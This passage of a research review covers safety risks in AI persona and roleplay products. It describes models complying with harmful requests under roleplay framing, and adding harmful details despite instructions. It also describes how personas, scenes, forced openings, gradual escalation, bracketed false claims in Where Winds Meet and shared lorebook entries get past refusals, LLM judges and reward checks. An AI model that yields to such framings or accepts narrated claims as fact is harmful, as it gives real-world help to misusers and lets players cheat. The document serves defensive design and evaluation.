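In the two-number example, v would be (1, 0). If τ is 5 and the current activations h are (2, 7), then h·v is 2 and h·v − τ is −3. The minimum of −3 and 0 is −3, and subtracting −3 times v from h gives (5, 7). This raises the position along the axis from 2 to 5 and leaves the second number, which might carry the topic of the conversation, at 7. Activations of (8, 7) would not change, because 8 is already above τ.

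The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions recorded across all the roles and the default assistant, which is roughly the assistant's average position. They capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

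That cut is relative, so a model that gave harmful replies 80% of the time would still give them about 32% of the time. Lu and colleagues also chose the best of many settings based on results from these same tests, so the figure may be somewhat too high.

The model could still play a character with capping. In one conversation, the researchers told Qwen to be an information broker who arranges insider trading. Without capping, it supplied unethical information. With capping, it still accepted the role but suggested legal alternatives or refused. This may be the paper's most useful result for a product designer, because it suggests that a model can take on a character's manner without giving the help the character would give.

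The evidence has several limits. Lu and colleagues report capping results for only two models, both already well behind the best ones when the paper appeared, and neither used step-by-step reasoning in the tests. The jailbreaks date from 2023, and people have since found others. *Social Priors* (2026), which studies how descriptions of users affect a model's cooperation, adds that drift along the axis doesn't show which other persona has appeared, and that capping may leave some persona changes in place. Capping also requires access to the model's internals, so the maker of the innkeeper app probably couldn't use it unless the model's supplier offered it.

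### Character platforms in use

Personas written for laboratory studies are tidier than the ones users write. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, a study for the 2026 NDSS security symposium, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025) tested 16 services where users create characters and publish them for others to talk to, including character.ai and JanitorAI.

On each platform, the researchers chose 100 of the most popular characters and 100 at random from the rest of the default listing. They divided 5,000 test questions among the popular characters, 50 each, and did the same for the random ones, starting a new chat for every question. The questions covered 16 categories, such as fraud, dangerous information and defamation. A model trained for the task rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a rating of 3 or higher as unsafe.

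The platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions on average, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models. The rate was just under 39% for the safest platform and about 80% for the worst, while every general model's was below 25%. Some of the widest gaps were in areas where general models do best, such as questions about false beliefs and unfair portrayals of groups, where their rate was close to zero and the typical platform's was around 60%.

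#### Which characters were less safe

Wei and colleagues then compared characters within each platform by subtracting the platform's overall rate from each character's own. The differences between characters were larger than chance would produce. They used another model to label each character's traits, and found these patterns:

| Trait | Characters with more unsafe answers | Characters with fewer unsafe answers |
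|---|---|---|
| Personality | Cruel, vain or corrupt: about 13 percentage points above the platform's rate | Humble, optimistic or diplomatic: about 10 points below |
| Occupation | Villain or member of a criminal group: more than 15 points above | Conventional professions and figures of authority |
| Relationship to the user | Enemy: about 8 points above | Acquaintance or friend: 4 to 5 points below |
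| Attitude to the user | Dislikes the user: 5 points above | Likes the user: about 2 points below |

A character's race and the place where the story was set had almost no relationship with safety. Popular characters gave more unsafe answers than random ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. This gives companies a reason to leave the least safe characters as they are, since making them safer might drive away some of their audience.

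A classifier trained on the traits picked out less safe characters with an *F1 score* of 0.81. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged characters that really are less safe) with recall (the share of less safe characters that the classifier catches), and a perfect score is 1. But Wei and colleagues trained and tested the classifier only on characters whose rate was either below the mean, which they called safer, or at least one standard deviation above it, which they called less safe. A real platform would also have to classify the characters in between, so it should expect more mistakes. The classifier was also weaker at predicting particular harms, with scores of around 0.7 at best for seven categories and below 0.67 for the other nine.

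#### What the comparison can't separate

The gap between 65.1% and 17.7% could come from the character platforms' models, their personas or both, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding a persona. Many of these platforms tune their models for looser dialogue, including sexual content, and this can weaken refusals on other subjects. Characters that were allowed to produce adult content were less safe than the others, even though the researchers didn't count permitted adult content as unsafe.

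The method may also have raised the rate. Wei and colleagues asked each question twice in a row and judged the two answers together, because some platforms cut replies short and some characters open with a fixed speech. A second attempt gives the model another chance to give an unsafe answer. They say they used the same method on the general models but don't specify whether that included asking twice.

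The model that judged the answers agreed with human labels on about 85% of a 500-answer sample, with an F1 score of 0.868. Its errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 47 percentage points unless they fall mostly on fictional characters. They might be somewhat concentrated there, because a villain's threats can look unsafe even when they give no one practical help. An unsafe rating therefore doesn't always indicate harmful compliance. Wei and colleagues accept that fiction with only inoffensive characters would lack depth.

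The comparisons within platforms are more convincing than the headline figure because the characters usually run on the same service. Even within a platform, though, certain traits tend to occur together. A cruel character is more likely to be a criminal and to dislike the user, and its author may have written other instructions that make the model less restrained.

### The same model with different personalities

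An experiment can separate these influences by keeping the model and questions fixed and changing only the personality. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with 25 personalities based on the Big Five, a standard set of traits in psychology. In the part of their work closest to a persona feature, they put a personality description of about 50 words in the system prompt and asked the model questions from eight areas of harm.

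One of the riskiest single traits was low conscientiousness, which makes the character careless, disorganised and undependable. Four models given this personality produced unsafe answers between 35% and 47% of the time. For one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 41.4%, compared with 3.3% with no persona and 3.8% with a character who was both conscientious and agreeable.

A reviewer who looks only for cruel personas could easily miss a careless one, because it sounds harmless by comparison. The danger may come from what carelessness implies about a character's attitude to rules, though the experiment doesn't establish that. The ranking of personalities from safest to riskiest was broadly similar across all four models, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.96. A company could therefore use results from one model to decide which personas to test first on another, but it would still have to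 measure the rates on the second model.

Models that reason before answering were only partly protected. Two of them gave unsafe answers 21.5% and 23.3% of the time when the system prompt described a personality.

Li and colleagues also added five harmless sample exchanges in the character's voice. The average unsafe rate fell from 31.6% to 2.8% on Gemma 3 27B and from 17.3% to 5.9% on Llama, but much less on the two Qwen models. The examples may work partly by showing the model what an acceptable answer looks like, whichever character it is playing. A product team can easily try this, provided it checks the result on its own model.

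The experiment used extreme personalities and single questions, and a model did most of the judging. It still gives better evidence than the platform study does that a short description alone can cause the change.

### Why models play villains badly

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Too Good to be Bad* that models play villains poorly, even though personas seem to loosen a model's policy easily. They gave 18 leading models 800 characters from existing fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels, and asked the models to continue a scene in character.

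Other models looked for places where the performance contradicted the character's traits and gave each lapse a severity from 1 to 5. The score was:

**S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T**

D is the total severity of the character's lapses, Dₘ is the severity of the worst one, and T is the number of times the character speaks. A character who speaks six times, with one lapse of severity 3 and another of severity 1, scores 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.6.

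Models' average scores for playing characters fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists. When playing villains, the models were worst at portraying hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness, and they often wrote shouting where the role called for scheming. In one scene, two rulers who should have been quietly manipulating each other traded insults and physical threats instead.

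Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which rewards honesty and helpfulness. That is plausible, and models known for strict safety training did rank low. But the researchers didn't compare the same model before and after such training, so there could also be other causes, such as villains being rarer in the fiction that models learn from. Villains made up only 2.6% of the portrayals in the collection the researchers took their characters from.

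The finding doesn't contradict the jailbreak results, because a model can be unconvincing as a poisoner and still give accurate information about poison. Someone with a harmful aim doesn't care whether the dialogue is subtle, but a reader of fiction cares a great deal and would be happy with a frightening poisoner who never names a dose.

A company that fixes one of these failures can make the other worse. If customers complain that the villains are dull, the easy response is to switch to a model with weaker refusals or tune the existing one for looser dialogue. This may improve the fiction, but it could also make the whole product more likely to help with fraud. A team that measures both fidelity and harmful compliance will at least notice when improving one has worsened the other.

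### Training a safe role into the model

In *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (October 2026), Pang, Hao and colleagues proposed making a safe character part of the model itself. A model that learns to refuse from examples may learn to open with a phrase such as "I cannot" without learning much about why it should refuse. An attack that gets past the opening would then meet little resistance.

Their method starts with a description of a fictional person who is honest, kind and competent at almost any task. A large model answers about 600 questions from personality and values questionnaires as that person, along with 240 harmful requests, which the person declines for their own reasons. The large model then turns the questionnaire items into everyday situations, such as meeting neighbours after moving house, so that a smaller model doesn't just learn to fill in questionnaires. The researchers train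 the smaller model on all these answers, without the description of the person.

They compared this with ordinary training on a similar amount of text, including refusals to the same 240 requests. The table gives the average percentage of attacks that succeeded. In the last two columns, the attacker forced the model to begin its reply as though it had agreed.

| Model | Ordinary training | Safe role | Forced opening, ordinary training | Forced opening, safe role |
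|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 7.7 | 1.8 | 65.1 | 23.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 15.3 | 8.7 | 42.6 | 16.5 |
| LRC-4B | 22.2 | 18.8 | 12.7 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.1 | 14.4 | 41.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 20.6 | 21.9 | 17.2 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.9 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 |

The first four are *base* models, which had not yet been through full assistant training. The safe role helped three of them on the standard tests and all four against a forced opening. It also made them less likely to refuse harmless questions. Llama, for instance, fully answered 54% of a set of harmless questions that sound alarming, compared with 30% after ordinary training.

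The last two models were already assistants, and the safe role did slightly worse than ordinary training on the standard tests. With a forced opening, it helped one model and hurt the other. Pang and colleagues suggest that an assistant already has a settled character, which the new one has to displace. Most companies that add a persona feature start from a finished assistant, so the results for these two models are the most relevant to them and give little reason to retrain.

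The idea has some support from other research. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports safety gains from adversarial training on personality statements, with no harmful requests in the training data. But Pang and colleagues used only small models of two to eight billion parameters, and they tested jailbreaks rather than products in which a user's chosen character stays in the context. Nobody yet knows how well a safe role learned in training would hold up over months of playing such a character.

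When they put the description of the good person in LRC-4B's system prompt instead of training on it, the share of attacks that succeeded fell only from 37.2% to 33.0%, while training brought it down to 18.8%. A line in the system prompt telling every character to be responsible is worth having, but a company shouldn't expect it to provide most of the protection.

### What a persona may change

These findings suggest dividing a character's traits into those that users can set freely, those that need testing first, and those that stay the same whoever is speaking.

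Users can probably set a character's name, accent, tastes, history and sense of humour with little risk. For example, Marta can become a gloomy sailor or a robot who loves opera. These choices may still move the model away from its usual assistant persona, but an unusual character need not be harmful, as with the angel in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

Personas that are cruel, careless, hostile towards the user or have criminal occupations need testing before release. The company can still offer them, since stories need villains and fools, but it could define their traits more narrowly. For example, a careless innkeeper could be described as someone who forgets her guests' names and burns the soup, rather than as someone who ignores all rules. Personas from a fixed menu are easier to test than ones users write themselves, which also require some way of reviewing what users write.

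A persona should not change the model's policy on real-world help. If Marta is a smuggler, she can boast about slipping past the harbour guards, but she should give the same answer as the plain assistant to a question about getting drugs through a real airport. The response to a user in crisis should also stay the same, even if the character has to break off the story, and so should the rules on sexual content. On the platforms that Wei and colleagues studied, characters that weren't supposed to produce adult content still gave unsafe answers to 46% of the questions in that category.

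Writing these rules into the persona can't guarantee that the model will follow them. A separate check on the finished reply helps because it doesn't have to stay in character. The check needs to distinguish a threat made by one fictional character to another from instructions that would work outside the story. Otherwise, it will block harmless dialogue from villains and miss usable smuggling instructions from a friendly character.

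## Roleplay scenes and facts the user narrates

A persona defines who is speaking, while a *roleplay scene* defines what is happening, why, and what the characters should do next. The persona Marta Fenn can be the same cheerful innkeeper at a wedding or in a besieged town, but the siege gives her reasons to talk about wounds and weapons. Users tend to write the character and the scene together, so a company that finds harmful replies in its logs can't easily tell which one caused them.

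### Separating the scene from the character

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, separated a request's harmful aim from its roleplay framing. They collected harmful requests from two public test sets and wrote a harmless version of each with the same topic, grammar and output format. They placed the requests inside four roleplay framings, each with three removable parts: a persona, a scenario that introduced the request as part of the scene, and instructions that set the task, the rules and the form of the answer. They tested four open models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters.

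Without a framing, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the test set. With a framing, the average refusal rate fell to between 0% and 10.4%. For three of the models, only the plain requests came with a short system message, which may explain part of the drop. Gemma does not accept system messages, so its comparison doesn't have this difference. Its refusal rate still fell from 52.7% to 4.2% on one test set and from 41.0% to 5.9% on the other, so the missing message probably doesn't explain most of the effect.

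In a separate test, the researchers kept the system message constant and tried all eight combinations of the three parts. These are the averages for three of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B:

| Parts around the request | Harmful compliance (%) | Refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 78.0 |
| Persona | 17.7 | 73.3 |
| Scenario | 19.3 | 64.0 |
| Instructions | 26.4 | 64.6 |
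| Persona and scenario | 50.5 | 23.6 |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9 | 40.3 |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8 | 23.7 |
| All three | 80.2 | 4.4 |

Each part of the framing has little effect alone. If the effects were additive, the full framing would produce harmful compliance about 36% of the time, less than half the actual rate. A team that tested its personas with plain questions, and its scene builder with the default assistant, would find a small risk in each and miss the large risk of combining them.

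The models refused equally often with the persona and scenario as with the scenario and instructions, but harmful compliance differed by 15 points.

When the fourth model, Qwen3 14B, is included, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points, adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points, and adding the persona to both raised it by 12.4 points. The persona figure is the least certain. Other models judged the replies and marked about 16% of their own labels as uncertain. If all those labels were resolved in the way least favourable to each effect, the scenario would still add 9.9 points and the instructions 17.9, but the persona could have lowered harmful compliance.

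The four models are small and well behind the current best, so the rates are weak evidence about a leading product. However, some checks suggest that the problem isn't confined to the smallest models. One framing raised harmful compliance in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B from 2.5% to 34.2%. Qwen3 was barely safer when allowed to reason before answering, and still gave harmful help about nine times in ten.

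### Why the refusal disappears

One possible explanation is that the scene hides the harm, so the model no longer recognises what the user wants. Chowdhury and colleagues found otherwise. They compared the model's activations for each group of harmful requests with those for the harmless twins. The average difference between the two, which we can call r, is a rough measure of how the model registers harm. They then measured the same difference with the framing in place, d, and calculated how much of the original remained:

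**score = (d·r) / (r·r)**

A score of 1 means the difference has kept its full strength, and 0 means nothing is left in the original direction. Suppose again that activations had only two numbers and r was (4, 0). If d is (3, 1), the score is 12/16, or 0.75. If d is (0.4, 1), the score is 1.6/16, or 0.1.

Those are close to the real results. For requests that the models refused when plain but not when framed, the score in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 while the model processed the request, but 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that open the reply. For requests that the models still refused when framed, the score at the opening was 0.26 to 0.30. The model still detects that the request is harmful, but this influences the start of its reply much less. The figures come from three models on one test set, and the other set gave a similar pattern.

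These models process text from left to right, so instructions placed after a request can't alter the activations from reading it. This partly explains the contrast and makes a high score at the request less surprising than it looks. Editing the activations provides better evidence. When the researchers added the lost difference back at the start of the reply, refusals returned, reaching 100% in the best settings. They tested this on the same requests they had used to calculate the edit, so the result shows that these activations affect refusal, but not how well the edit would work on new requests.

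Another edit moved the opening activations towards their average without the scenario. On requests not used in the calculation, it cut harmful compliance by 54.5 points in Llama and 71.7 in Gemma. But it raised refusals of the matching harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, too large an increase for any roleplay product.

A narrower edit to three small components of Llama looked much better, cutting harmful compliance by 56.2 points under one framing while raising refusals of harmless requests by only 0.4 points. However, even before the edit, only 14.3% of replies to harmless requests under that framing were useful, so there were few useful replies to lose.

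With the scenario and instructions in place, the judge also rated between 32% and 43% of replies to the harmless twins as harmful, depending on the model. Nobody had independently checked the twins, and the judge may have been too strict. But the scene may also have drawn out harmful material that the request did not ask for. If so, a check that reads only the user's latest message would miss it.

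### Narrated facts in Where Winds Meet

Scenes also contain claims about what has happened, and players of Where Winds Meet learned to exploit such claims. According to PCGamesN's *Wuxia action RPG Where Winds Meet rockets up the Steam charts*, the game marks its chatbot characters and players can avoid them. These characters set small tasks and reward success with friendship and gifts. Soon after the worldwide release in November 2025, players found that they could collect the rewards without doing the tasks.

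The chatbots describe their own gestures in brackets, and GamesRadar+ explains that players began to do the same. One character, Lie Buxi, was searching for her two brothers. Notebookcheck reports that when a player wrote in brackets that the brothers had appeared, she thanked the player and treated the task as complete. Another player gave a character an imaginary cat.

Players could also repeat a character's words as a question. In PCGamesN's example, a character asks for a buried treasure chest, and the player replies "The buried treasure chest?" and keeps echoing the character until it thanks the player and ends the conversation. The tricks had been circulating on Reddit for about a day when GosuGamers covered them in *Where Winds Meet players outsmart AI NPCs to easily get sidequest rewards*.

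The brackets probably work because earlier bracketed text in the conversation described things that really happened in the story. When the player adds another line in the same form, the natural continuation is to treat it as true, as a good partner in improvised theatre would. This is appropriate for storytelling, but it causes a problem because the game also seems to use the model's judgement to decide who has earned a reward.

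Outsiders disagree about the exact mechanism. All Things How's *Where Winds Meet AI chat turns NPCs into improv partners* describes a hidden check on whether the conversation reached a particular outcome. Spilled says the chats have no underlying quest conditions and the language model alone determines the result. Either way, the reward depends on the content of the conversation.

That is reasonable for some tasks. Zhao Dali, a lonely guard, has to end up believing that he might find a wife, and only something that reads the conversation can judge whether the player has encouraged him. Lie Buxi's task, however, depends on whether her brothers have actually returned. If the game doesn't record where they are, the model can judge only from the conversation, half of which the player writes. EVE Online's reward formula had the same fault, because it relied on prices that the people collecting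 the reward could set.

The stakes here were low, since one of Zhao Dali's gifts raises a player statistic by only a single point. But players can also use false claims to get past content rules. Kotaku describes a player who apparently told a chatbot that her husband had died and got a reply so raunchy that a Reddit moderator removed the screenshot. In Where Winds Meet's *Dev AMA Recap (July 8)* (2026), the developers promised severe penalties for exploiting unintended mechanics but did not mention the chatbots. Punishing players seems a poor response to this exploit, because someone who types an action in brackets may only be joining in the story.

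### Keeping state in code

A game's *state* is its record of what is currently true, such as where each character is and what they carry. Ordinary games keep this record in code. Huang, Li and Fang (2026), in *Orchestrated Reality*, argue that games built on language models tend to let the model change the state through its prose, with nothing to check the changes. They call these changes "unvalidated writes".

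Their alternative lets the model propose a change but not make it. In their example, a player walks from the town square into a tavern:

1. **Plan.** The software looks up the relevant records, such as the player's position and the people nearby, and gives them to the model with the player's message.
2. **Diff.** The model writes the next piece of story and, separately, a proposed change to the records: the player's position becomes the tavern.
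3. **Validate.** Code checks that the change has the right format, that whoever proposed it has permission to alter that record, and that the game's rules allow it.
4. **Apply.** If the change passes, the software saves it and adds it to a log.

Suppose Marta offers 50 coins for a brass key she dropped at the mill. A player who has never been to the mill types, in brackets, that they hand her the key.

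| | The model decides | Code decides |
|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Asks the model whether the player has finished the task | Reads the message as an attempt to give the key, and looks in the player's inventory |
| What it finds | The story says that Marta has the key | The player has no key |
| What the model writes | Marta thanks the player | Marta looks at the player's empty hand and laughs |
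| Reward | 50 coins | None |
| If the player repeats the message | Perhaps another 50 coins | None |
| If the player really has the key | 50 coins | The code moves the key, pays 50 coins and closes the task |

The model still has to interpret the message and may misread it. When code keeps the records, a misreading usually means only that an honest player has to try again, whereas a model that decides the outcome can give away the reward.

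The permission check also protects players from one another in shared scenes. In LambdaMOO, Mr. Bungle harmed people by writing actions for their characters. A permission check prevents this by letting players control only their own characters. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (2026) points out that, without one, a hostile player can also influence a shared character in ways that affect everyone who meets it later in the session.

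#### Checks that still rely on a model

A product can use a second model to monitor the first, but users may still get around it. *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) describes a fantasy game in which one model tells the story and another, the judge, decides whether each action a player tries is allowed. The judge reads the player's text along with the state of the room and the game. Nine experienced players tried the game. All had at least one action rejected, and six generally considered the rejections legitimate, but six also said the checks were fairly easy or easy to get around.

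One of the researchers' test attacks shows why this can happen. A player wants to open a locked door and adds that the character is an experienced thief who knows how to open simple locks. The judge has to decide whether to accept this claim. If the game kept a list of each character's skills, code could check the claim against it.

Code can also reintroduce the same weakness. *Codified Finite-state Machines for Role-playing* (2026) has a model turn a character's behaviour into explicit states, with coded rules for moving between them. This makes roleplay more consistent, but the rules depend on yes-or-no questions about the scene's text. If one question is whether the brothers have come home, a player could change the answer by writing that they have. The check has to use a record that the player can't change through narration.

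#### What this leaves unsolved

The case for keeping state in code is supported more by reasoning than by measurement. Huang and colleagues describe their system as work in progress. About five people used it informally over three months, and the pilot tests were too noisy to give a reliable figure. *PAYADOR* (2025), an earlier storytelling system, also ties the model to structured data so that the model can't change the story world unexpectedly.

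The code doesn't check the prose, so Marta might announce that she is paying 50 coins when the code has paid none. Unrecorded details can also change. In one of Huang and colleagues' sessions, a character's missing finger moved from one hand to the other. Recording everything wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a character in a large open world may depend on hundreds of facts, and the software has to choose which ones to put in the context.

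For safety, the most useful facts to keep in code are those that unlock something, such as the player's verified age or the story's content rating. The model can read these settings, but nothing said in the story should change them. Many other claims have no record to check against. If a player writes that they are a nurse and asks about a fatal dose, the innkeeper app cannot verify this. As with a persona, the claim should not change what real-world help the model gives.

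### Escalation over many turns

A player can also reach an extreme result gradually by inventing a series of small facts. PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs* quotes a player who persuaded Zhao Dali that the player's character was pregnant with his child. The player then demanded child support, told him that the child had died, and planned to reveal that he was a character in a video game. All Things How reports that he eventually talked about voids and being a "willing slave". Conversations like this still sometimes earned the player a reward.

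Once Zhao has accepted the pregnancy, the context contains both the player's claim and his own agreement with it. To go along with the demand for child support, the model then has to accept only one more thing. A message about the child's death would be baffling at the start of a conversation, but by this stage it follows naturally. Lu and colleagues found that models can move away from their usual character during long emotional conversations, which suggests that gradual change can happen without a persona or a deliberate plan. The game stories are anecdotes that players shared because they were funny, so they show that escalation happens but not how often.

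How a product shortens long conversations could make this worse. In Berlaimont and colleagues' game, the model summarises each piece of narration to save space in later prompts. If a false claim gets past the judge, the summary may include it as an ordinary event, with no sign that the player made it up. A safer summary would keep the player's claims separate from events that the code has confirmed.

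Checking one message at a time will miss a harmful request spread over ten. Reviewing the whole conversation can reveal the build-up, but it also includes the story that made each step seem reasonable. It therefore makes sense to combine this review with the separate check on each finished reply that personas also need.

Another option is to restart the conversation. Where Winds Meet has a button that clears the character's memory of it, which All Things How recommends to players who get stuck. This removes the invented facts that have built up, but it also lets a persistent player try again without penalty. The innkeeper app could clear the scene after a serious problem and have its code count how often this happens on each account.

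### AI Dungeon's 2021 filter

AI Dungeon, an early roleplay product, shows how badly a rushed response can go. The Utah company Latitude launched the text adventure in December 2019. Players typed what their characters did or said, and OpenAI's technology wrote what happened next (Simonite, 2021, *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*).

In early 2021, Latitude learned that players were publishing stories that depicted the sexual exploitation of children. AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, the company's own account, says that OpenAI then changed its content policy to prohibit such material. Latitude agreed with the ban but had very little time to enforce it. It could adopt OpenAI's filters, which also blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games, or quickly build its own. It built its own, fearing that OpenAI would otherwise shut the game down. Utah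 Business reports that Latitude began a test on 26 April without telling players.

The filter blocked so many harmless stories that even players who understood the policy had trouble writing. Techdirt describes keyword searches of private stories, a method bound to make mistakes on this subject because a scene of a parent kissing a child goodnight can share several words with one that sexualizes a child. Latitude had also promised to keep allowing consensual adult content, and the report preserved by the AI Incident Database warned that blocking some sexual material while permitting the rest would be difficult.

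The automatic system also banned some players by mistake. Latitude's staff then read private stories to satisfy OpenAI's requirements, which players saw as an invasion of privacy. In complaints collected by TechSpot, one user objected to the privacy violations and the lack of openness, called the filter completely broken, and said the AI was still producing the forbidden material.

That last complaint had a basis. Players found unsafe text in the data Latitude had used to adapt the model, and the company later concluded that OpenAI's underlying model had also learned from unsafe text. So the AI sometimes introduced the forbidden material itself, and Latitude banned some players for passages they had not written. In a roleplay product, the user and the model write the same story, so a company needs a record of who wrote each line before it punishes anyone.

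Latitude stopped reading private stories in August 2021. That month it also agreed with OpenAI that players would no longer be locked out when their input triggered OpenAI's filter. It has since changed its main AI supplier and no longer depends on a single supplier.

Latitude's *How does content moderation work?* describes the later approach, which limits what the AI can write, above all to prevent content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. The software generates several possible replies to each message and delivers one that passes the filter. If none passes, the player sees an explanation and some ways to continue. The company does not flag, suspend or ban anyone for private single-player stories, and no human reviews them.

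Generating several replies makes false alarms much less annoying. If a filter wrongly blocked 5% of replies and its mistakes were independent, it would block all three replies to a message only about once in 8,000 messages. In practice the replies all continue the same scene, so the filter's mistakes will tend to occur together and it will block all three more often than that.

The method also lets more harmful replies through than a single attempt would in scenes that have already turned harmful. Suppose half of the possible replies are harmful and the filter catches nine in ten of those. A harmful reply would reach the player 5% of the time with a single attempt, but about 9% of the time if the software kept trying until a reply passed, because the software would replace each blocked reply with another draw from the same scene. Latitude has not published figures for either kind of error.

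Stories and scenarios that AI Dungeon players publish must follow community rules. An AI gives each scenario an age rating before publication, and the scenario's author can ask a human to review the rating. According to Latitude's *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon*, the story-writing AI's safety setting now defaults to "Safe" and the search filter to "Teen", and players can change both. A player can therefore write adult stories in private without seeing other people's while browsing.

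## Stored facts, character cards and memory

The claims that players typed in brackets in Where Winds Meet lasted only until someone cleared the character's memory. Other features allow *knowledge injection*, in which people store such text and the software adds it to later contexts without anyone retyping it. The stored text can outlast the conversation, and its author may be someone the user has never met.

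### Four ways to store text

A lorebook inserts an entry when its trigger word appears, as with the washed-out bridge near Marta Fenn's inn. SillyTavern's *World Info*, part of the manual for a chat program that people run on their own computers, explains that the software searches the recent conversation for trigger words and inserts the text of every matching entry, without its title or trigger words. The entry's author chooses where the text goes, such as before or after the character's description. Entries nearer the end of the context have more effect on the reply.

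An author can also make an entry permanent or keep it active for a set number of messages. Entries can trigger one another in both SillyTavern and NovelAI, a story-writing service.

A *character card* stores the description a product uses to build a persona. Luker's *Character Card Basics* explains that the app sends this text to the model when someone chats with the character, and that cards in the common V2 format are usually image files showing the character's portrait. Chatbot Manager's *V2 AI Character Cards, Additions to V1* (2025) describes a field for a system prompt that can override the app's own, although the card's author can include a placeholder that keeps the app's text as well. Another field holds instructions that come after the conversation so far. When SillyTavern exports a character, it also includes the character's main lorebook in the card.

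Uploaded files are often too long to include whole, so the software uses *retrieval*. It splits the files into passages, picks the few that best match the user's question, and adds only those. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write this as:

**r = G(i ⊕ D ⊕ q)**

Here q is the question, D is the set of retrieved passages, and i is an instruction such as "answer using only these documents". The symbol ⊕ joins them into one text, from which the model G produces the reply r.

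With *saved memory*, the model or a separate program writes short notes during a conversation, and the software adds them to later conversations. The user supplies the facts but may never see how the notes are worded.

| Feature | Who writes the text | When it enters the context | How long it lasts | Who else it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorebook | A user or a character's creator | When a trigger word appears, or always | Until someone deletes the entry | Anyone who uses a character that includes it |
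| Character card | The character's creator | With every message | Until the creator changes it, though copies remain | Anyone who chats with the character or downloads the card |
| Uploaded file | Often someone other than the person who uploads it | When a passage matches the question | As long as the file stays in the collection | Anyone who searches the same collection |
| Saved memory | The model or the software, from what the user says or shares | In later conversations | Until it expires or someone deletes it | Usually only the user, unless several people share the memory |

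### Facts that work as instructions

All four features share a weakness. As David C explained with the example of instructions hidden in CVs, nothing in a language model enforces a separation between commands and data. kwaroran's *Lorebook*, the manual for another chat program, accurately calls each entry "a piece of prompt". Suppose the creator of Marta, the innkeeper, adds one of these entries with the trigger word "bell":

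| Entry | What Marta probably does when a guest mentions the bell |
|---|---|
| The inn's bell cracked last winter and now makes a dull clunk. | Mentions the clunk |
| After the evening bell, reply only in rhyme. | Speaks in rhyme |
| After the evening bell, everyone at the inn speaks in rhyme until dawn. | Speaks in rhyme |

The last entry is worded as a fact about local custom, but it changes Marta's replies as much as the direct order does. A filter that searched lorebooks for commands would miss it. Blocking such entries would also defeat the purpose of a lorebook, which is to tell the model how people and things in the story behave.

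The model can't reliably tell who wrote a piece of text. Chat models learn to give system messages priority, so a message's role is the best indication they have of who wrote it. But SillyTavern lets the author of a lorebook entry choose whether the software inserts it as a system, user or assistant message. This causes little trouble when the author is also the person running the program. Once the author shares the entry in a character card, their text can enter a stranger's context as a system message, as if the operator had written it.

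### Harmless documents and unsafe replies

Stored text can weaken refusals even if it contains no instructions and nothing harmful. An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without five retrieved paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave many more unsafe replies with the paragraphs. For Llama 3 8B, the rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

Harmful documents explain little of this. Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer. Llama gave unsafe replies 31.5% of the time with those sets and 7.9% of the time with the safe ones. Weighting each rate by how common the sets were gives the overall figure:

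**0.053 × 31.5% + 0.947 × 7.9% ≈ 1.7% + 7.5% = 9.2%**

About four-fifths of the unsafe replies came when the documents were safe. In one case, a model turned a passage on how to counter climate change denial into a speech promoting denial. In others, the model added harmful details from its own knowledge, despite an instruction to use only the documents. The effect varied widely between models. With safe documents, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe replies rose from 3.6% to 11.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

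The two versions of the test also had different instructions. In the retrieval version, the model was instructed to answer from the documents, which may account for part of the increase.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) separated some of the possible causes by asking five small open models 346 harmful questions with no documents, with documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked it, and with random harmless documents. The random documents produced the safest replies, so a longer context doesn't by itself weaken refusals. But some of that safety was superficial, because the models often declined only on the grounds that the documents didn't cover the question.

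All five models were least safe when the documents included the answer. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 15.9% of the harmful questions correctly with no documents and 82.9% with the answer available. This matters more when users search someone else's collection than when they upload their own files, because they already have the information in their own files. When the documents were on topic but didn't include the answer, three models were about as safe as with no documents, or safer. Phi-4 was slightly less safe, and Qwen was clearly less safe.

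Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, tested whether even a warning could have this effect. They gave eight open models real web pages along with harmful requests, and another model scored the replies from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| Page in the context | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Off topic | 1.72 |
| On topic and opposed to the harmful act | 2.25 |
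| On topic and directly helpful for the act | 2.91 |

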